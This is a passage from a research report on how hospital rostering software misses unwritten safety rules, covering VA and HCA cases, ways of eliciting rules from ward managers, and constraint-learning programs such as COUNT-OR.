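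VA planned software updates for February and April 2024 to repair the queue. On March 9, between the two planned updates, it launched the system at a sixth site, a large Chicago-area hospital it shares with the military. The inspectors had warned that the same faults would affect more patients there because a bigger staff changes its schedules more often.

### HCA's nurses and Timpani

Unlike the VA cases, a current dispute involves optimization. HCA Healthcare is a for-profit American company with 186 hospitals. It developed its rostering system, Timpani, with the software company Palantir, and the system started at nine sites in 2023. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* reports that nearly 80 HCA hospitals now use Timpani to forecast staffing needs and optimize schedules.

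HCA has described the system's inputs several times. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, each nurse has a profile listing the roles they can perform and the shifts they prefer. The software combines these profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a human then reviews. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, the company's chief analytics officer, Mangesh Patil, includes experience among the inputs. HCA Healthcare (2025) wrote in its magazine that Timpani ensures "the right mix of experience levels" on shifts.

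So if Timpani staffed a night only with newly qualified nurses, HCA couldn't easily claim that no one had thought of skill mix. But a rule can be an aim without being enforced as a constraint. "The right mix" could mean one experienced nurse on every shift or an average over the month. It could be a hard constraint or a small penalty that a few shift requests outweigh. The builders might also have a good general rule but lack a ward's exception, such as a nurse with ten years' experience who has never worked with heart patients.

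At a protest on August 27, 2026, Rebecca Speas, a nurse in Mission Hospital's cardiac unit, said that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" for a shift and doesn't allow for how specialized some of the work is (Cardinal & Pine, *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital*). *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports that nurses at several locations complained about staffing and about the system ignoring their shift preferences.

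*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the combined experiences of real nurses. Susan works a night shift that she had asked not to work, after failing all week to find anyone who could override the scheduling system. Because she is a composite, her story can't establish what happened at any one hospital. The Mexican newspaper El Financiero reports in *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) that nurses in a new study of hospital AI said a scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row.

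These complaints don't all point to the same fault:

| Complaint | Possible faults | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored shift preferences | Underweighted, or overruled during a shortage | The penalty weights, and which shifts were hard to fill |
| Six shifts in a row | Omitted, misbuilt or underweighted | Any limit on consecutive shifts, and how the software counts them |
| Skeleton crews | Misbuilt forecast, or overruled to save money | Staffing targets, and forecasts compared with actual patient numbers |
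| Specialized work | Omitted or underweighted | The skills listed in nurses' profiles, and the rules that use them |

Ignored preferences are the weakest evidence of a tacit safety constraint, since they are seldom about safety and HCA names them as an input.

The six shifts could have come from software that checked each week separately, which looks harmless. Many American hospital nurses work three 12-hour shifts a week, so such software could join two weeks' shifts into six long days in a row, just as a roster that ignores the previous month can. The British policies that Drake studied would allow six ordinary days in a row but not six long ones.

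The complaint about skeleton crews is the most serious for patients, but it probably has the least to do with tacit constraints. Any rostering system needs a number of nurses for each shift, and somebody has to set that number or approve the forecast behind it. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that nurses planned a protest in Tampa, Florida, on December 2 and claimed that the software was meant to cut staffing. If they are right, Timpani cuts staffing by design rather than because someone overlooked safe staffing, and interviewing ward managers about their unwritten rules wouldn't fix it.

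Speas's point about specialized work fits an omitted rule better. A profile might record that a nurse can work in a cardiac unit but not whether they have cared for a patient in the first hours after heart surgery. A charge nurse would know this and avoid scheduling a shift where no nurse had that experience. But HCA lists skills among Timpani's inputs, so whether such a rule is missing depends on how detailed the skill categories are, which only someone with access to the profiles and the constraints could check.

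The two sides also disagree about who makes the final decision. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, claims that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions. HCA presents it as a tool for nurse leaders, with human review of each schedule. This matters for telling the faults apart. If a ward manager can change the roster, leaving an unsafe night on it is partly the manager's decision, and might be a case of overruling. If the manager can't change it, knowledge they haven't shared with the builders can't affect the roster, even at the last minute.

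Both sides have interests in the outcome. The union wants HCA to end its contracts with Palantir, and it objects to Palantir's politics as well as its software. At the Asheville protest, Speas also condemned the company's work for US immigration enforcement and the armed forces. Nurses who speak at a protest aren't a random sample of Timpani's users, and those with decent rosters have little reason to contact a reporter. HCA has reason to praise Timpani because it has spread the system to dozens of hospitals. Its claim that Timpani has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours could be true even if the rosters got worse.

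Neither hours saved nor complaints about staffing measure what happened to patients. HCA introduced Timpani at different hospitals at different times, so it could compare falls, late responses to deteriorating patients and staff injuries before and after each launch, using hospitals still waiting for the system as a control group. To look for a missing rule about experience, it could also count the nights with no experienced nurse on each ward. The politics of either side would hardly explain a rise after the launch, but the rise still wouldn't show which of the four faults caused it.

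### Why incident reports rarely name a missing rule

The published VA investigations probably underrepresent scheduling failures caused by omitted rules, because inspectors normally compare what happened with what a policy required, which makes breaches of written rules easiest to find. In Columbus, a 2019 notice specified three calls and a letter, so inspectors could state exactly what was missing. In Spokane, they found no policy on undeliverable orders and had to argue from a general principle, even though the unknown queue had affected far more patients. The investigations therefore don't establish that most scheduling failures come from rules that were misbuilt or overruled.

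Most bad schedules also never lead to incidents. If two newly qualified nurses run a ward on a quiet night and nothing goes wrong, nobody has anything to report. If the ward manager spots the problem and swaps a shift, the roster is safe by the time anyone works it. The VA asks staff to report close calls as well as harm, but a manager who fixes six rosters a year would probably regard those fixes as ordinary work.

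When a patient is harmed, the roster is far back in the chain of causes. Suppose a patient deteriorates at three in the morning and two inexperienced nurses call the doctor an hour late. The incident form will probably describe a late call and recommend more training or a reminder to check blood pressure, and the nurses may be blamed for the effects of a roster that software produced weeks earlier. VA rates software hazards by how severe the harm is, how often it happens and how hard the problem is to detect. These ratings help decide what to fix first, but they don't show what rule the builders had received.

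British safeguards have similar limits. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the NHS, listed "red flag" events that should make a ward in England review its staffing. One is having fewer than two registered nurses on the ward during any part of a shift. A shift staffed by two nurses who qualified last month wouldn't trigger it. Coroners in England and Wales have a broader remit, because they must report any risk of future deaths that an inquest reveals, whether or not a policy mentions it. But an inquest concerns a particular death, so the coroner would learn about a missing rostering rule only if a witness explained why those two nurses were on duty together and traced the decision to the software.

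Trouble tickets go to the people who built the system. A scheduler can report that an appointment has vanished, since everyone agrees that it should be there. It is harder to report that the software has done something foolish that its rules allow, because the supplier can truthfully reply that the system works as designed. One VA scheduler told the inspectors that he had stopped sending tickets because Oracle's staff would say either that they couldn't fix the issue or that it wasn't their problem. A low number of tickets may therefore mean only that people have given up reporting problems.

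The findings of even a good investigation may not reach the people who build the next system. At VA, the team that analyzes an incident keeps the root causes confidential among its members and local leaders so that staff can speak freely. It shares only what it labels "Lessons Learned". In Columbus, the team identified one such lesson, about suicide prevention, but local leaders never passed it on to staff.

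A small change to the incident form might help. Whenever staffing, bed choice or appointment times could have contributed to an incident, the investigator could show the original schedule to an experienced scheduler from another ward and ask what they would have changed. The investigator would not mention the outcome, because almost any roster looks unwise to someone who knows that a person died. If the scheduler objects to something, the investigator can ask where the rule behind the objection is written, then check whether the software's builders ever received it.

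## What do interviews, observation and draft schedules bring out?

Investigators can show an old roster to an experienced scheduler to look for a missing rule after something has gone wrong, but builders can look for the same rule before the system goes live. They can interview ward managers, hold a workshop with them, watch them work, ask about recent staffing problems, or ask them to criticize a draft roster. Experts leave rules out for different reasons, so a method that uncovers a rule someone thought was too obvious to mention may not uncover one they are keeping secret.

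### Interviews

In an unstructured interview, the analyst asks an expert to talk about the work and follows up on anything unclear. Ferrari and colleagues taped their 34 interviews and identified 232 remarks that had confused the analyst. When the experts came from outside software, the most common causes of confusion were a term the analyst didn't know (30% of remarks) and a clash with what the analyst already believed about the field (21%). The researchers judged that 96% of these experts' confusing remarks led to something unspoken.

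One expert, a physician, wanted software to help general practitioners identify diseases from skin symptoms. The physician complained that GPs sent too many patients to dermatologists, so the analyst assumed the goal was fewer referrals. Later the physician mentioned patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. This was a wrong diagnosis rather than an unnecessary referral, and the analyst pointed out the inconsistency. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was to help doctors recognize when a disease might be severe. Software that only reduced referrals could have kept some seriously ill patients from seeing a specialist.

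A ward manager might similarly say, "I need somebody strong on Saturday nights." The analyst could ask whether "strong" means experienced, able to lift a heavy patient, or willing to argue with a doctor, and the answer might be a rule about skill mix. But "I need two nurses on at night" sounds clear, so the analyst probably won't ask anything. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work when the analyst misunderstands without noticing, or when the expert says nothing connected to the missing fact. An interviewer who used to be a nurse might even miss more, because fewer remarks would sound strange.

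Interviews work best for rules the expert can state but assumes everyone knows. They are also the most private of these methods, which helps when a rule is based on a complaint or an informal agreement. They work less well for rules the expert recalls only in a particular situation, and for judgments the expert can't explain.

### Workshops and questionnaires

Experts in a workshop can remind and correct each other. The team that wanted to detect early dementia from people's computer use held two half-day workshops, with six clinicians and researchers at the first and five at the second. The first group agreed on a list of mental abilities to consider, such as short-term memory, but couldn't link any of them to computer use in the time available.

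In the second workshop, the team gave the experts 68 cards to react to. Each card described an error or oddity in how someone used a computer, and the experts sorted them by the severity of dementia they suggested. This produced a ranked list for each level of severity. Working alone, each expert then filled in a questionnaire on 22 behaviors. All the experts agreed that four behaviors, including opening a series of wrong folders before finding the right document, strongly suggested a problem. For 12 behaviors, the team reported 75% agreement. It concluded that the experts didn't have the knowledge to provide a complete model.

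To look for rostering rules, hospitals could give ward managers cards that each show the staff for one night. The managers would sort the cards into safe and unsafe, first alone and then together. If three managers disagree about a night when the only experienced nurse comes from another ward, the builders of the scheduling system learn that the rule for such nights isn't settled. They couldn't have learned this by interviewing one manager. They shouldn't average the answers, because that could produce a rule that none of the managers follows.

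Group discussions are poorly suited to bringing out confidential information. A ward manager who dealt informally with a nurse's drug error is unlikely to explain this to colleagues, and may not do so in a questionnaire either if the scheduler's builders can tell who answered.

### Watching people work

Developers at DNV, the ship-certification company, already had a lot of contact with the surveyors who would use their software. After the three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, the developers ran online tests with the same group every two or three months. Sporsem and colleagues then interviewed nine people at the company, including three surveyors, and followed seven surveyors at work for one or two days each. The researchers dressed like the crew and crawled through storage tanks with the surveyors.

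They found several things the developers hadn't known. Surveyors often had to wait without warning, for instance while the crew tested a tank for gas, and used the time to record faults. The new application needed too many taps for such short breaks, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand. They also went through drawings and checklists with the captain to agree on the day's work, often around a computer screen. The surveyors hadn't mentioned this to the developers because they considered it an informal part of the job, irrelevant to software.

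Observation was less successful at turning judgment into rules. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding a ship to check all the lights certified for explosive surroundings, and he went on to find many other faults. Asked why, he mentioned experience, clues he had picked up while boarding, and a "gut feeling". The researchers learned that surveyors notice things like fresh paint, an untidy deck and a tense crew. Knowing this would help a developer understand the job, but it doesn't provide a rule that a program could follow.

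DNV had also lost a useful feature in an earlier change of software. The old paper checklists automatically marked new items in red, but the digital version didn't, so surveyors had to search through menus to find out what was new. It takes little experience to explain why the red marking mattered, but a developer who copied only the words on the checklist would miss it. An analyst in a hospital should therefore ask what the colors, arrows and scribbles on a paper roster mean.

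An observer can ask a ward manager about each roster change as it happens, such as an unexplained decision to move a nurse off Sunday. The observer also needs to stay after the schedule is finished, because the manager then handles shift swaps and has to decide whether one nurse can safely replace another. The emergency department at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut has about 200 nurses and makes a schedule every six weeks. Na, Pauphilet and colleagues report in *Optimization Automates Emergency Department Nurse Scheduling at Hartford Hospital* that this took staff 88 hours by hand. Only 12 of those hours went on building and balancing the schedule, while 48 went on daily team sheets and 24 on managing shift swaps.

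Observation also misses some rules. Sporsem and colleagues note that people may work differently when observed, so a ward manager might follow the official policy during the visit and change the roster afterwards. An observer will probably not see a rule that matters only twice a year during an 80-hour study, and won't see one that no human roster would ever break.

### Asking about last week's gaps

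Researchers can also ask managers what they did about particular problems, a method called the critical incident technique. In *The challenge of rescheduling nursing staff*, Clark, Moule and colleagues (2014) used it at a British mental health trust. They logged staffing shortages on four wards for a week and counted 66, of which 59 involved a qualified nurse. They then interviewed the wards' three managers for one to two hours each. Keeping a log helps because people asked to recall problems tend to choose dramatic ones.

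In the interviews, managers strongly preferred to fill gaps with somebody who already knew the ward. One explained that when the nurse covering a shift doesn't know the ward, the support worker has to do more to keep it safe and may have less time for patients. A manager also described a patient who had absconded, and thought that staff familiar with the ward would probably have prevented it. Software that only counted qualified nurses would not distinguish between those who knew the ward and those who didn't.

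The managers' informal methods would also have been easy to miss. One had a list of people to ring, and all the wards used paper rosters, in at least one case against instructions. The managers didn't trust the electronic system, which had once lost a month's roster. A builder who studied only that system's data would have had an incomplete and sometimes outdated picture of how the wards found cover.

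Clark and colleagues recommend that a program for filling gaps account for managers' preferences for and against particular staff. Like Gymnaste's unexplained "never" rules, this could let favoritism into the software. For the rule about knowing the ward, the program could instead count each person's recent shifts there. The manager could then check whether the count matches their own view of who knows the ward.

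This was a small study at one trust, as the paper acknowledges, and the absconding case is one manager's account. The method can find only rules connected to problems that have happened. It suits rules that a manager remembers when thinking about a real case, such as whom not to send to a ward with aggressive patients.

### Why a bad draft brings out a rule

It is easier for a ward manager to notice what is wrong with a draft roster than to list every rule, which requires imagining everything that could be wrong with a roster. The draft also fills in details that the manager's description left open. For example, "two nurses on at night" becomes "Iris and Jo on Sunday", and the manager can see at once that both are newly qualified. This is probably why Yamanashi's head nurses revealed implicit rules only when they had a generated roster to criticize.

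An optimizer's draft is better than a random one at prompting managers to state unspoken rules. On the invented six-nurse ward, a random roster might be safe, but a manager reviewing the optimizer's first choice is certain to see an unsafe night. Once the builders add the missing rule, the next draft may break another unstated rule, so they need to repeat the review.

Draft review can reveal rules that nobody has needed before, such as including someone who worked the day before, because an optimizer may propose rosters that no human would. It also helps with judgments that the manager can't explain, because "not that night" is useful even without a reason. It doesn't reveal a rule that the drafts already happen to follow.

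The manager also has to spot the problem. A six-week schedule at Hartford contains about 3,600 shifts. The hospital's software shows each nurse as a row and compares the number of staff on each shift with the target. Two beginners on the same night could be many rows apart, and the total would still match the target. The software can also print a daily team sheet with the names in each position, which would probably make unsafe combinations easier to find.

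### What changed after staff saw the drafts

Hartford's researchers began sending draft plans to the department's leaders in late 2020. Their software first decides how many nurses each area of the department needs and then assigns individuals. In Toronto, Anderson, Bodur and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes*, describe a tool that gives part-time staff shifts according to preference and seniority. They tried it in three pilots at one care home, each covering two units and 83 to 92 staff. These are the main changes that the two teams made after talking to staff, some of them before the first full proposal:

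| Project | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford | Keep staffing for the most critical patients at its existing level | Safety rule |
| Hartford | Let nurses move between areas when demand changes | More flexibility |
| Hartford | Penalize departures from existing staffing levels | Stability |
| Hartford | Adjust the balance between shortages and cost | New weights |
| Hartford | Give recent patient numbers more influence | Better forecast |
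| Toronto | Define the exceptions to the seniority rules | Clearer version of a known rule |
| Toronto | Tell nurses that ranking a shift low won't cost them shifts | Better instructions |
| Toronto | Set new deadlines for preferences and leave requests | Better data |

Only one of the eight is clearly a new safety rule, and it came before Hartford's first full proposal. Na and colleagues don't say whether the leaders volunteered it or objected to an early result. The Hartford leaders also wanted to put quality of care ahead of savings, which concerns safety too, but this led to a change in weights. Under the definitions of the four faults, this counts as underweighting something the builders already knew about.

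The leaders' objections changed the result. The first full proposal, for summer 2021, cut shifts by 8%. In the four areas that Na and colleagues tabulate, it removed a net 22 nurse shifts a week. The revised proposal removed 18 and left most weekdays alone, but both proposals removed ten shifts every Sunday. The penalty for departing from existing staffing levels may have protected some unstated rules, since those levels had been in place for decades and may have reflected past problems. The penalty couldn't protect a rule about who works with whom, because it applied only to the number of nurses.

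The count probably misses some rules that came up later, when Hartford's managers reviewed individual rosters. The rosters needed frequent changes for reasons that included nurses' dissatisfaction, availability and "manager preferences". That last category could contain both safety rules and favors. Sending every change back to the researchers took too long, so the team built software that let managers edit and regenerate rosters themselves. But a manager who can easily fix an unsafe night has less reason to tell anyone about the rule it broke, so the software may make the same mistake in the next roster. A box for recording the reason for each edit would help, if managers had time to fill it in.

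Hartford's objective may also conflict with something Clark's managers cared about. It rewards giving nurses a variety of positions, and a test schedule raised the average from one position per nurse to 4.6 over six weeks. Variety can make work more interesting and give nurses wider experience, but it could also mean that fewer people on a shift know their area well. Hartford limits each nurse to positions that match their experience and qualifications, but that doesn't ensure they have worked there recently.

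The Toronto project shows how much work it can take to define a familiar rule. The city's seniority rules put part-time staff in four tiers, each with a minimum number of shifts per two-week block. Senior staff should get their minimum before anyone junior gets a shift. After that, the software compares each person's surplus, the number of shifts assigned minus the minimum. A junior nurse shouldn't have a larger surplus than a senior one, unless an exception applies.

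Anderson and colleagues studied the existing documents and interviewed managers, nurses and scheduling clerks. The interviewees disagreed about when an exception applied and what to do when seniority conflicted with another scheduling rule. Practice differed between homes and sometimes within the same home. The researchers worked with the interviewees to write a single definition.

They also had the software show why a nurse hadn't been given a shift. In one example, the third most senior nurse got exactly the minimum of eight shifts, while six more junior nurses each got one more than their own minimum. This looked like a mistake, but beside each shift that the senior nurse had offered to work and didn't get, the software printed a code for the reason, such as being too close to another shift. Managers could use the codes to check that an exception applied, and this was instrumental in convincing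 the city that the rosters followed the rules. Seniority is mainly a matter of fairness, but a similar display could help with safety. If it showed why the software had put Iris and Jo on Sunday, a manager could see which rule or request had kept Eve off that day.

Some wards already have staff comment on drafts. Rönnberg and Larsson (2010), in *Automating the self-scheduling process of nurses in Swedish healthcare*, describe a pilot of software for wards where nurses schedule themselves. Nurses first choose shifts without seeing anyone else's choices. They then review the combined roster and trade shifts until it meets the ward's staffing needs, and the head nurse approves it. A nurse might refuse a trade because it would leave two beginners alone, which makes the unwritten rule explicit. Software that went straight from requests to a finished roster would remove this opportunity to bring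 up such rules.

The same could happen at the Norwegian maternity ward in Beckmann and Klyve (2016), *Optimisation-Based Nurse Scheduling for Real-Life Instances*. Making the roster by hand took six weeks and involved bartering over shifts, which the ward manager considered unfair. The manager gave the researchers continuous feedback while they built a model for the ward's 69 employees. The model's roster met 89.8% of requests, compared with 85.3% for the handmade one, and obeyed all the scheduling rules, some of which the handmade roster broke. The manager wanted to use it. But builders should ask why a handmade roster breaks a rule before they call it a mistake. For example, someone might have put an extra midwife on a shift because two of the others were new.

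### What the low rate of adoption shows

In a 2007 study that Anderson and colleagues cite, Kellogg and Walczak found that hospitals had implemented only about 30% of the scheduling models that researchers had published. They attributed the low rate to a lack of early communication with nurses and schedulers, solutions that weren't designed around nurses, and weak links between academics and software vendors.

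The first of these reasons fits the idea that models fail because they lack the ward's unwritten rules. Builders who don't talk to schedulers early will miss many of those rules. But the 30% figure doesn't measure how many models failed for this reason. Hartford's team spent 2022 trying to connect its software to the commercial program that links shifts to payroll, then gave up and built a separate system. A smaller team might have abandoned the project then, even if its model contained every rule the nurses knew.

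Adoption also doesn't prove that a model is complete. Managers may accept software with missing rules because they can correct its rosters by hand, or because nobody has noticed the problem yet. The accounts from Hartford and Toronto both describe successful projects, and the people who built the software wrote them. Teams whose draft schedules angered the nurses and ended the project may have learned more about unwritten rules, but they have less reason to publish.

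### What it costs in staff hours

These studies weren't designed to compare how much time each method takes, but they give a rough idea. The workshop figures below assume eight-hour days and four-hour half-days.

| Method | Time in the study |
|---|---|
| Interviews about staffing gaps | 3 to 6 hours of managers' time, plus keeping the log |
| Two dementia workshops | About 44 hours of experts' time |
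| DNV's three-day workshop | About 1,200 hours of surveyors' time |
| Watching DNV's surveyors | Over 80 hours of observation, while the surveyors did their normal work |

DNV's workshop took about 15 times as many hours as observation, even though observation has a reputation for being time-consuming. The comparison favors observation because it leaves out travel, safety equipment and the time spent analyzing 59 pages of notes. Sporsem and colleagues believe that even a few days of observation could have saved developers many hours, though they didn't measure this.

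Na and colleagues mention frequent weekly meetings to review drafts in early 2023 but give no total. They estimate that the finished software saves 78 of the 88 hours that each schedule used to take. If a department like Hartford's spent 100 hours looking for missing rules, it would get that time back in about eight weeks. In Toronto, the work fell from as much as tens of hours to 15 minutes for most schedules. But managers have to spend the time before they save any, while they are still making rosters by hand.

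Leaving a rule out takes up staff time too. Clark and colleagues estimate that a staffing gap typically takes four hours of staff time: one and a half each for the manager and a qualified nurse, and one for a support worker. It takes longer if the person covering doesn't know the ward. At four hours each, the 66 gaps would have taken the four wards 264 hours in a week, or about seven full-time jobs, so the estimate probably describes the harder cases. Software that kept filling gaps with staff who don't know the ward could use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

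No published trial seems to have compared these methods for finding unwritten scheduling rules. Sporsem and colleagues write that, in software development generally, researchers seem to accept that no technique has an advantage over structured interviews. That may not hold for rules that people struggle to put into words. A hospital group could test this by using interviews, observation and draft review in turn on several similar wards, counting the new rules each method produced and the hours each one took, and asking managers from other hospitals which rules protect patients. The order would have to vary between wards, because the first method used would collect the rules that any of them could have found.

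## Can the missing rules be learned from past schedules?

Interviews, observation and draft review all take up managers' time. Many hospitals have years of old rosters, which record what managers decided even when they couldn't explain why. Constraint learning uses a computer to infer scheduling rules, either from past schedules or from people's answers to questions about proposed ones. If a ward manager has never left two beginners alone at night, a program might detect the pattern and infer a rule that nobody mentioned.

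### COUNT-OR on a four-nurse roster

Kumar, Teso and De Raedt (2018), in *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors*, describe COUNT-OR, a program that learns rules by counting. Their example roster has four nurses, three days and three numbered shifts, which could be early, late and night:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Early | Late | Late |
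| Nurse 2 | Late | Early | Night |
| Nurse 3 | Night | Off | Early |
| Nurse 4 | Night | Night | Early |

COUNT-OR works in four steps:

1. It turns the roster into a block of ones and zeros, with one cell for each combination of nurse, day and shift. Here there are 36 cells, and 11 of them contain a one.
2. It counts along each dimension and each combination of dimensions. Counting along a nurse's row, for example, gives the number of days that nurse worked.
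3. It takes the smallest and largest of these counts as the lower and upper limits of a rule.
4. It deletes limits that no roster could break, such as "at least 0 days".

These are some of the results for the example:

| What the program counts | Counts | Rule it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked by each nurse | 3, 3, 2, 3 | At least 2 |
| Nurses working each day | 4, 3, 4 | At least 3 |
| Nurses on each shift | 1, 1, 2 on day 1; 1, 1, 1 on day 2; 2, 1, 1 on day 3 | Between 1 and 2 |
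| Shifts per nurse per day | 0 or 1 | At most 1 |

It drops "at most 3 days worked" because the roster has only three days. Separate functions measure runs, such as the most days in a row anyone works.

A ward manager would recognize "at most one shift a day" as a real rule, but "at most two nurses on a shift" may only reflect how few nurses there are. Each additional roster can widen the learned limits but never narrow them, so accidental limits gradually disappear.

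To test COUNT-OR, Kumar and colleagues had a solver generate 10,000 rosters that obeyed 11 rules from an international rostering competition. They gave the program some of these rosters and compared the rules it learned with the original 11. They did this for hospitals with 10, 31 and 49 nurses, using 28-day rosters with four shifts a day. Every roster that the learned rules allowed also obeyed the original rules. After 50 examples, the learned rules allowed about 90% of the valid rosters. Learning from those examples took about six seconds, but a real ward would need nearly four years to produce 50 such rosters.

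The perfect score follows from how the researchers set up the test. If the true limit is five days in a row and no example breaks it, the longest run in the examples is at most five days. The learned limit can therefore be too strict but never too loose. This holds only if COUNT-OR can express all the true rules, as it could here, and no example breaks one. The researchers also knew all 11 rules in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well the program finds rules that nobody has stated.

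### Copying old rosters without writing down rules

Ben Said and Mouhoub (2024), in *Machine Learning and Constraint Programming for Efficient Healthcare Scheduling*, try what they call implicit learning. Their programs find patterns in old rosters and generate similar ones without listing the rules. One method, Apriori, comes from research on which products shoppers buy together, and here it looks for nurses who often work together. In an example with five nurses over seven days, Nurses 1 and 2 work together twice, both times with Nurse 5, so the program infers that Nurse 5 should work whenever Nurses 1 and 2 are both on duty.

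Another of their methods also gives weight to nurses' preferences. Two more use probabilities to fill gaps in a partly finished roster or generate a new one.

The tests used benchmark data instead of hospital rosters, with the number of nurses cut from 25 to five for simplicity. For most of the methods, the score was the distance between the old and new rosters, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching cells. A lower score means the rosters are more alike. Apriori scored 5.83 and COUNT-OR 6.78. If the cells hold only ones and zeros, the old and new rosters differed in 34 and 46 cells respectively. The method for filling gaps got 11 of 16 assignments right.

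This score is a poor guide to safety. Replacing the only experienced nurse on a Sunday night with a beginner changes two cells, which gives a distance of 1.41. Harmless changes to thirty cells give a distance of 5.48, so the dangerous roster gets the better score.

Ben Said and Mouhoub point out that implicit learning protects confidentiality, because nobody has to disclose the constraints. This helps with sensitive rules, since a ward manager who never leaves a certain nurse in charge could pass on that practice without explaining it. But Ben Said and Mouhoub also acknowledge that it is uncertain which constraints the new rosters satisfy. With no rule to check, the manager couldn't tell whether the program had learned the practice.

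### Four years of schedules from a nursing home

In *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling*, Suenaga, Furuta and Ono (2025) used 48 months of real schedules from a nursing home with about 20 staff in Kagoshima, Japan. Their program learned from 36 months and then made schedules for the other 12.

It fills in four templates:

- sequences of shifts that a particular person has worked, from two to seven days long
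- sequences that anybody has worked
- how many times a month each person works each kind of shift
- how many people work each shift on each day of the week

The program treats the sequences it finds as the permitted ones, so anything that hasn't happened before counts against a new schedule.

Old schedules also contain patterns the manager used only because there was no alternative. The researchers tried to filter these out in three ways. They ignored days with fewer than 1.25 times as many available staff as needed. They left a person out for any month in which that person had requested more than half of their days off. They also dropped sequences that occurred less than 0.15 times a month on average, or fewer than six times in 36 months. The filters for short-staffed days and heavy leave cut the number of personal sequences from 5,867 to 4,953. One of the excluded patterns was a day shift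 immediately after a night shift.

The researchers checked the new schedules against rules they had obtained by interviewing the manager. None of the schedules broke a hard constraint, with or without the filters, and the filters reduced the number of overlong runs of day shifts. About two leave requests a month went unmet in the manager's own schedules, and none did in the program's. But the researchers had added the rule about requests by hand, along with rules for new staff and some others that were easy to establish in interviews.

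This may not uncover a tacit safety constraint. For four years, the researchers had drafted the past schedules and the manager had revised them, so some of the patterns may come from the researchers' own earlier rules. None of the templates concerns who works with whom. The researchers also had too little data to learn rules for all 16 kinds of shift, so they merged every day shift into one type. Whoever works one of those merged shifts leads the day team, so the program couldn't learn anything about who should lead.

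### Asking about rosters that nobody has made

Past rosters contain only what managers chose to do. A program can also invent a roster and ask whether it would be acceptable. Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, explain the usual procedure:

1. The program lists every candidate rule that it can express.
2. It generates a roster, or part of one, that obeys the rules learned so far but breaks at least one candidate.
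3. If the user accepts the roster, the program deletes every candidate that the roster breaks.
4. If the user rejects it, the program asks about smaller and smaller parts until it finds the places at fault. It then tries different nurses in those places to identify the rule.
5. It stops when it can't generate another roster that would tell it anything new.

Their nurse-rostering test covers one week with three shifts a day and five nurses on each shift, so the program has 105 places to fill from a staff of 18. Of the 32,760 candidate rules, 885 are true, and all of these are instances of two general rules: nobody works twice on the same day, and nobody works the last shift of one day and the first shift of the next. A ward manager could quickly state both, but the program has to learn whether they apply to each pair of places.

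The number of questions per rule depends on how the program narrows down a rejected roster. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) compares QuAcq, where this number grows with the logarithm of the roster's size, with MultiAcq, where it grows in proportion to the size. Repeatedly halving the suspect part narrows 105 places to one in about seven steps. The total across all rules can still be large. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), an earlier paper by Tsouros's team, reports about 5,000 to 7,200 questions for an irregular Sudoku with 811 rules. The team later cut the number of questions by up to 72% by training a classifier to predict which candidate rules were likely to be true.

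Starting from past rosters also helps. Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, first infer candidate rules from a few good rosters and then use questions to remove the false ones. Their nurse-rostering problem has 21 true rules. The third column below shows what happened when the program skipped the step that checks these candidates:

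| Example rosters | Candidate rules inferred | Valid rosters allowed without checking | Questions needed to allow them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 24% | 423 |
| 10 | 50 | 39% | 312 |
| 20 | 35 | 60% | 174 |
| 50 | 28 | 85% | 75 |

These figures are approximate, because another table in the same paper gives 33% and 275 questions for five examples. At half a minute each, 423 questions would take about three and a half hours and 75 would take less than 40 minutes, neither longer than a round of interviews.

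A real ward manager would probably be harder to learn from. One of these runs took 19.4 seconds, including 275 answers, so the answers must have come from a program that already had the correct rules. A person will make mistakes by the two-hundredth question. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) found that QuAcq and similar programs are sensitive to wrong answers, because small errors can spread as the program builds on what it has learned. Tsouros and colleagues leave the handling of wrong answers to future work.

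A yes or no also contains less information than a manager's comment on a draft. A program that receives only "no" can't distinguish a dangerous roster from one that is just unfair to somebody, whereas a manager can explain what is wrong. Nabeshima and colleagues spent about a year improving one ward's rules at Yamanashi, using the head nurse's criticism of a new roster every four weeks. Even with that help, they still call their model inherently incomplete.

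### When the old rosters break the rule

COUNT-OR sets its limits at the most extreme values in past schedules. Suppose a ward normally allows four nights in a row, but one nurse worked seven during a flu outbreak. COUNT-OR would set the limit at seven. An optimizer could then schedule seven nights in a row every month, although the manager had accepted such a run only once, in an emergency.

Even the small example roster has this problem. If the shifts are early, late and night, Nurse 4 goes straight from the second night shift into an early shift. A program that learned permitted sequences from this roster would include night followed by early.

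*Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a program that learns from both good and bad examples but doesn't yet handle mislabeled ones. An old roster with an unsafe night is mislabeled if the hospital files it as acceptable. Managers do approve rosters that break rules, so this limitation could matter on a real ward.

Smet's method tolerates breaches, but people still have to supply the rules. It sets each rule's weight at (n − v)/n, where n is the number of times the rule applied and v is the number of times the rosters broke it. A rule broken on 20 nights out of 100 gets a weight of 0.8. One bad night therefore doesn't eliminate a rule, but important rules that are hard to keep still get too little weight. Smet calculated the weights from the head nurse's original rosters, before changes for illness, so they probably left out many emergency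 exceptions.

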